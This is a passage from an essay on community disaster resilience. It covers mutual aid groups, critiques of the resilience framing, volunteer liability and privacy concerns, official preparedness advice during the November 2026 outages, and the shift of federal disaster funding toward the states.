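A group does not have to stay active to be ready, though. Occupy Wall Street had lost its camp and was mostly inactive by the time Sandy hit, yet its old contacts were enough to start a relief effort overnight. For a neighborhood preparing for an outage, a list of home addresses that somebody updates twice a year may be more useful than a program that wears its members out.

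### The case against praising resilience

After the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, posters in New Orleans quoted the civil rights lawyer Tracie Washington: "Stop calling me resilient." She complained that each time officials call people resilient, they feel free to do something else to them. The geographers Danny MacKinnon and Kate Driscoll Derickson made a similar argument in 2013, saying that government agencies define resilience from outside and then make communities responsible for it.

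Neighbors can share only what they have, so a policy that relies on them protects rich areas better than poor ones. Officials who expect residents to cope also come under less pressure to strengthen the grid or keep clinics open, and this can happen without anyone intending it.

Emergency managers reply that in the worst disasters no outside help will be there. Card, then a FEMA branch chief, drew this lesson from Puerto Rico in *Every Community an Island* (2021). Card thinks Americans rely too much on federal aid. Under the national response plan, each level of government asks the one above it or its neighbors for help, but the plan doesn't cover disasters that overwhelm all of them. Communities would then be "on their own" for long periods, so Card wants officials to include local organizations in planning beforehand.

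The reply is convincing for the first days, because no government, however much it spends, can put a paramedic at every door when the phones are out. It is much weaker for the months that follow, when Puerto Ricans needed dialysis and hospital generators that neighbors could not supply. Card also blames the severity of the damage partly on years of disinvestment that had left the island's roads, grid and water system fragile, a problem that training residents would not have fixed.

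Both neighbors and governments leave people out. Daniel Aldrich found that after the 2004 tsunami, village councils in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu organized relief well for their own members but often excluded widows and Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste system. Junia Howell and James Elliott reported in 2019 that wealth inequality grew more in American counties that received more FEMA money, after accounting for the amount of damage. Moving responsibility back to government would therefore not be enough to protect the poorest people, because the rules for who gets the money would matter too.

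One practical test of whether officials are using resilience as an excuse is whether they fund it. A city that asks residents to look after one another is sharing the burden if it also buys them a generator, but critics are right to call resilience an excuse if the city only asks.

### Liability, records and informants

The 2013 Homeland Security study of Occupy Sandy found weaknesses in planning, information sharing, training and staffing, and recommended that FEMA correct them. If the internet failed, training response teams to use social media would help little, and any shared record of needs would have to be kept on paper. The staffing advice would remain the most useful, because a group could still walk to the office of an official it already knew.

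The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields volunteers for nonprofits and government bodies from most lawsuits over ordinary carelessness. It does not protect the organizations, or volunteers who cause harm with a car or boat that requires a license or insurance, so it leaves out much of what the Cajun Navy does. In 2016 a Louisiana state senator, Jonathan Perry, proposed training and permits for volunteer boat crews, partly so that police would let them through roadblocks. Many volunteers objected that the state wanted to regulate people for helping.

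Sharing records is difficult because relief workers need names and addresses, but a list of people who are ill and live alone would be useful to a burglar. Officials can also misuse such records by accident. In 2019 the Homeland Security Department's inspector general found that FEMA had given a contractor unnecessary personal details about 2.3 million disaster survivors, including bank information for some.

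Activists also have reason to fear surveillance. FBI documents released in 2012 showed that agents had monitored Occupy Wall Street. Brandon Darby, an early leader of Common Ground Relief in New Orleans, later became an FBI informant and said so publicly in 2008. Scott Crow, one of the group's founders, obtained more than 400 pages of FBI records about himself. Groups that know this history may refuse to put their members' names on a city list, even if the official asking for them only wants to deliver water.

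A less obvious risk is that government support absorbs the group. A group that takes public money may have to screen volunteers, keep office hours or drop its politics, and then it works much like the agencies whose gaps it used to fill. Officials can avoid some of this by offering help that needs little supervision, such as keys to a school building, a radio or a place at the morning briefing. FEMA helped Occupy Sandy in this way by lending it a warehouse.

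### What officials told people in November 2026

Two days before the run of American outages that began on November 12, *Why Canadians should be prepared to survive 72 hours without essential services* (Niari, 2026) reported that governments in several countries were renewing calls to prepare for three days without help. A week later, Canada's public safety department denied having issued any new order. It said the 72-hour advice was long-standing and that no single threat was behind it (Van Dyk, 2026, *Emergency stockpiling*).

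American advice was mostly about supplies. The table's information on FEMA comes from *Doomsday Readiness* (Skinner, 2026), and its information on the cities comes from *Major Cities Update Emergency Advice as Mass Outages, Weather Events Hit US* (Skinner, 2026).

| Source of advice | Supplies | Neighbors |
|---|---|---|
| FEMA's kit list | Three days of water and food, plus 28 other entries, including a whistle, cash and local maps | Not mentioned |
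| Public Safety Canada | Enough for 72 hours | Not mentioned |
| New York City | Have a plan, gather supplies, stay informed | Not mentioned |
| San Francisco Fire Department | Three days of food and water, medications, power banks, printed documents | Not mentioned |
| Chicago | Keep winter supplies and know where the warming centers are | Check on relatives, friends and neighbors |
| Directors of the Disaster Research Center | More than three days' worth, and a printed list of phone numbers | Get to know them |

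The blanks are partly due to format, since a kit list covers objects and a social media post is short. FEMA's separate guidance on power outages does tell people to check on neighbors. Still, these were the messages people saw during a week of worry, and none told residents where to meet if their phones stopped working.

James Kendra, a director of the Center, told Skinner that knowing your neighbors "is also a form of preparedness" and that nearly every disaster study has shown the importance of emergent groups. Tricia Wachtendorf, also a director, advised people to check whether those who depend on them, such as a child at college or a parent in assisted living, have what they need and know the plan.

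Kendra also said that "three days is not enough." Sweden recommends supplies for at least a week, and Germany suggests ten days where possible. Many households cannot afford to store that much. Robin Cox, a professor at Royal Roads University in Canada, said a plan, a contact list and copies of bank details might be the most that some families could manage. Getting to know the neighbors is free, so it is good advice for poor households, but critics of resilience distrust such advice when it is offered on its own.

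### Federal disaster money

Congress last passed a supplemental disaster bill, which pays for long-term rebuilding, on December 21, 2024. In its *NGA Letter on disaster supplemental appropriations bill* (2026), sent on December 4, the National Governors Association asked for another to cover housing, infrastructure and economic recovery. Governors of both parties want it before the end of the year, according to the association's *Governors Urge Action on Disaster Funding* (2026). FEMA pays for the immediate response from a separate fund, and in June a House panel backed a larger FEMA budget for 2027, as Devitt (2026) reported in *House appropriations panel boosts 2027 FEMA funds*.

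States may soon have to pay for much more themselves. On October 20, FEMA's administrator, Cameron Hamilton, told state officials that they needed the money and staff to handle most disasters without federal help, and that changes could begin within six months. *FEMA chief tells states to prepare to go it alone on disasters* (Miller, 2026) quotes a Politico report based on a recording of the speech. The administration had not announced any change by then and was still approving aid. But approvals were taking longer, and denials fell disproportionately on Democratic-led states, according to an Associated Press analysis reported in *Blue states hit hardest by Trump disaster aid denials, analysis says* (ABC 10 News San Diego, 2026).

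Oregon shows how large the gap could be. The state's emergency managers asked for $353,000 of state money for 2027 to 2029 for the program that reimburses public bodies for cleanup and repairs, and expected $232.2 million from the federal government, according to Whole Community News' *FEMA administrator says responsibility must shift to states* (2026). That is about $660 of federal money for each state dollar. Oregon wrote rules for its own version of the program in 2026 but did not fund it. Culvyhouse (2026) reported in August, in *Trump and Congress want states to take on more responsibility*, that West Virginia's lawmakers have also left their state ill-prepared for a larger role.

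Most of this money rebuilds roads and public buildings after a disaster, so losing it would have little effect on the first three days of an outage. The loss would matter more beforehand, because a state that has to save for its own recovery has less to spend on hubs and training.

Hamilton also described a plan for "national mutual aid," in which states would help one another recover. States already lend each other crews and equipment under an interstate compact, but the compact would help little in an outage that affected many states at once.
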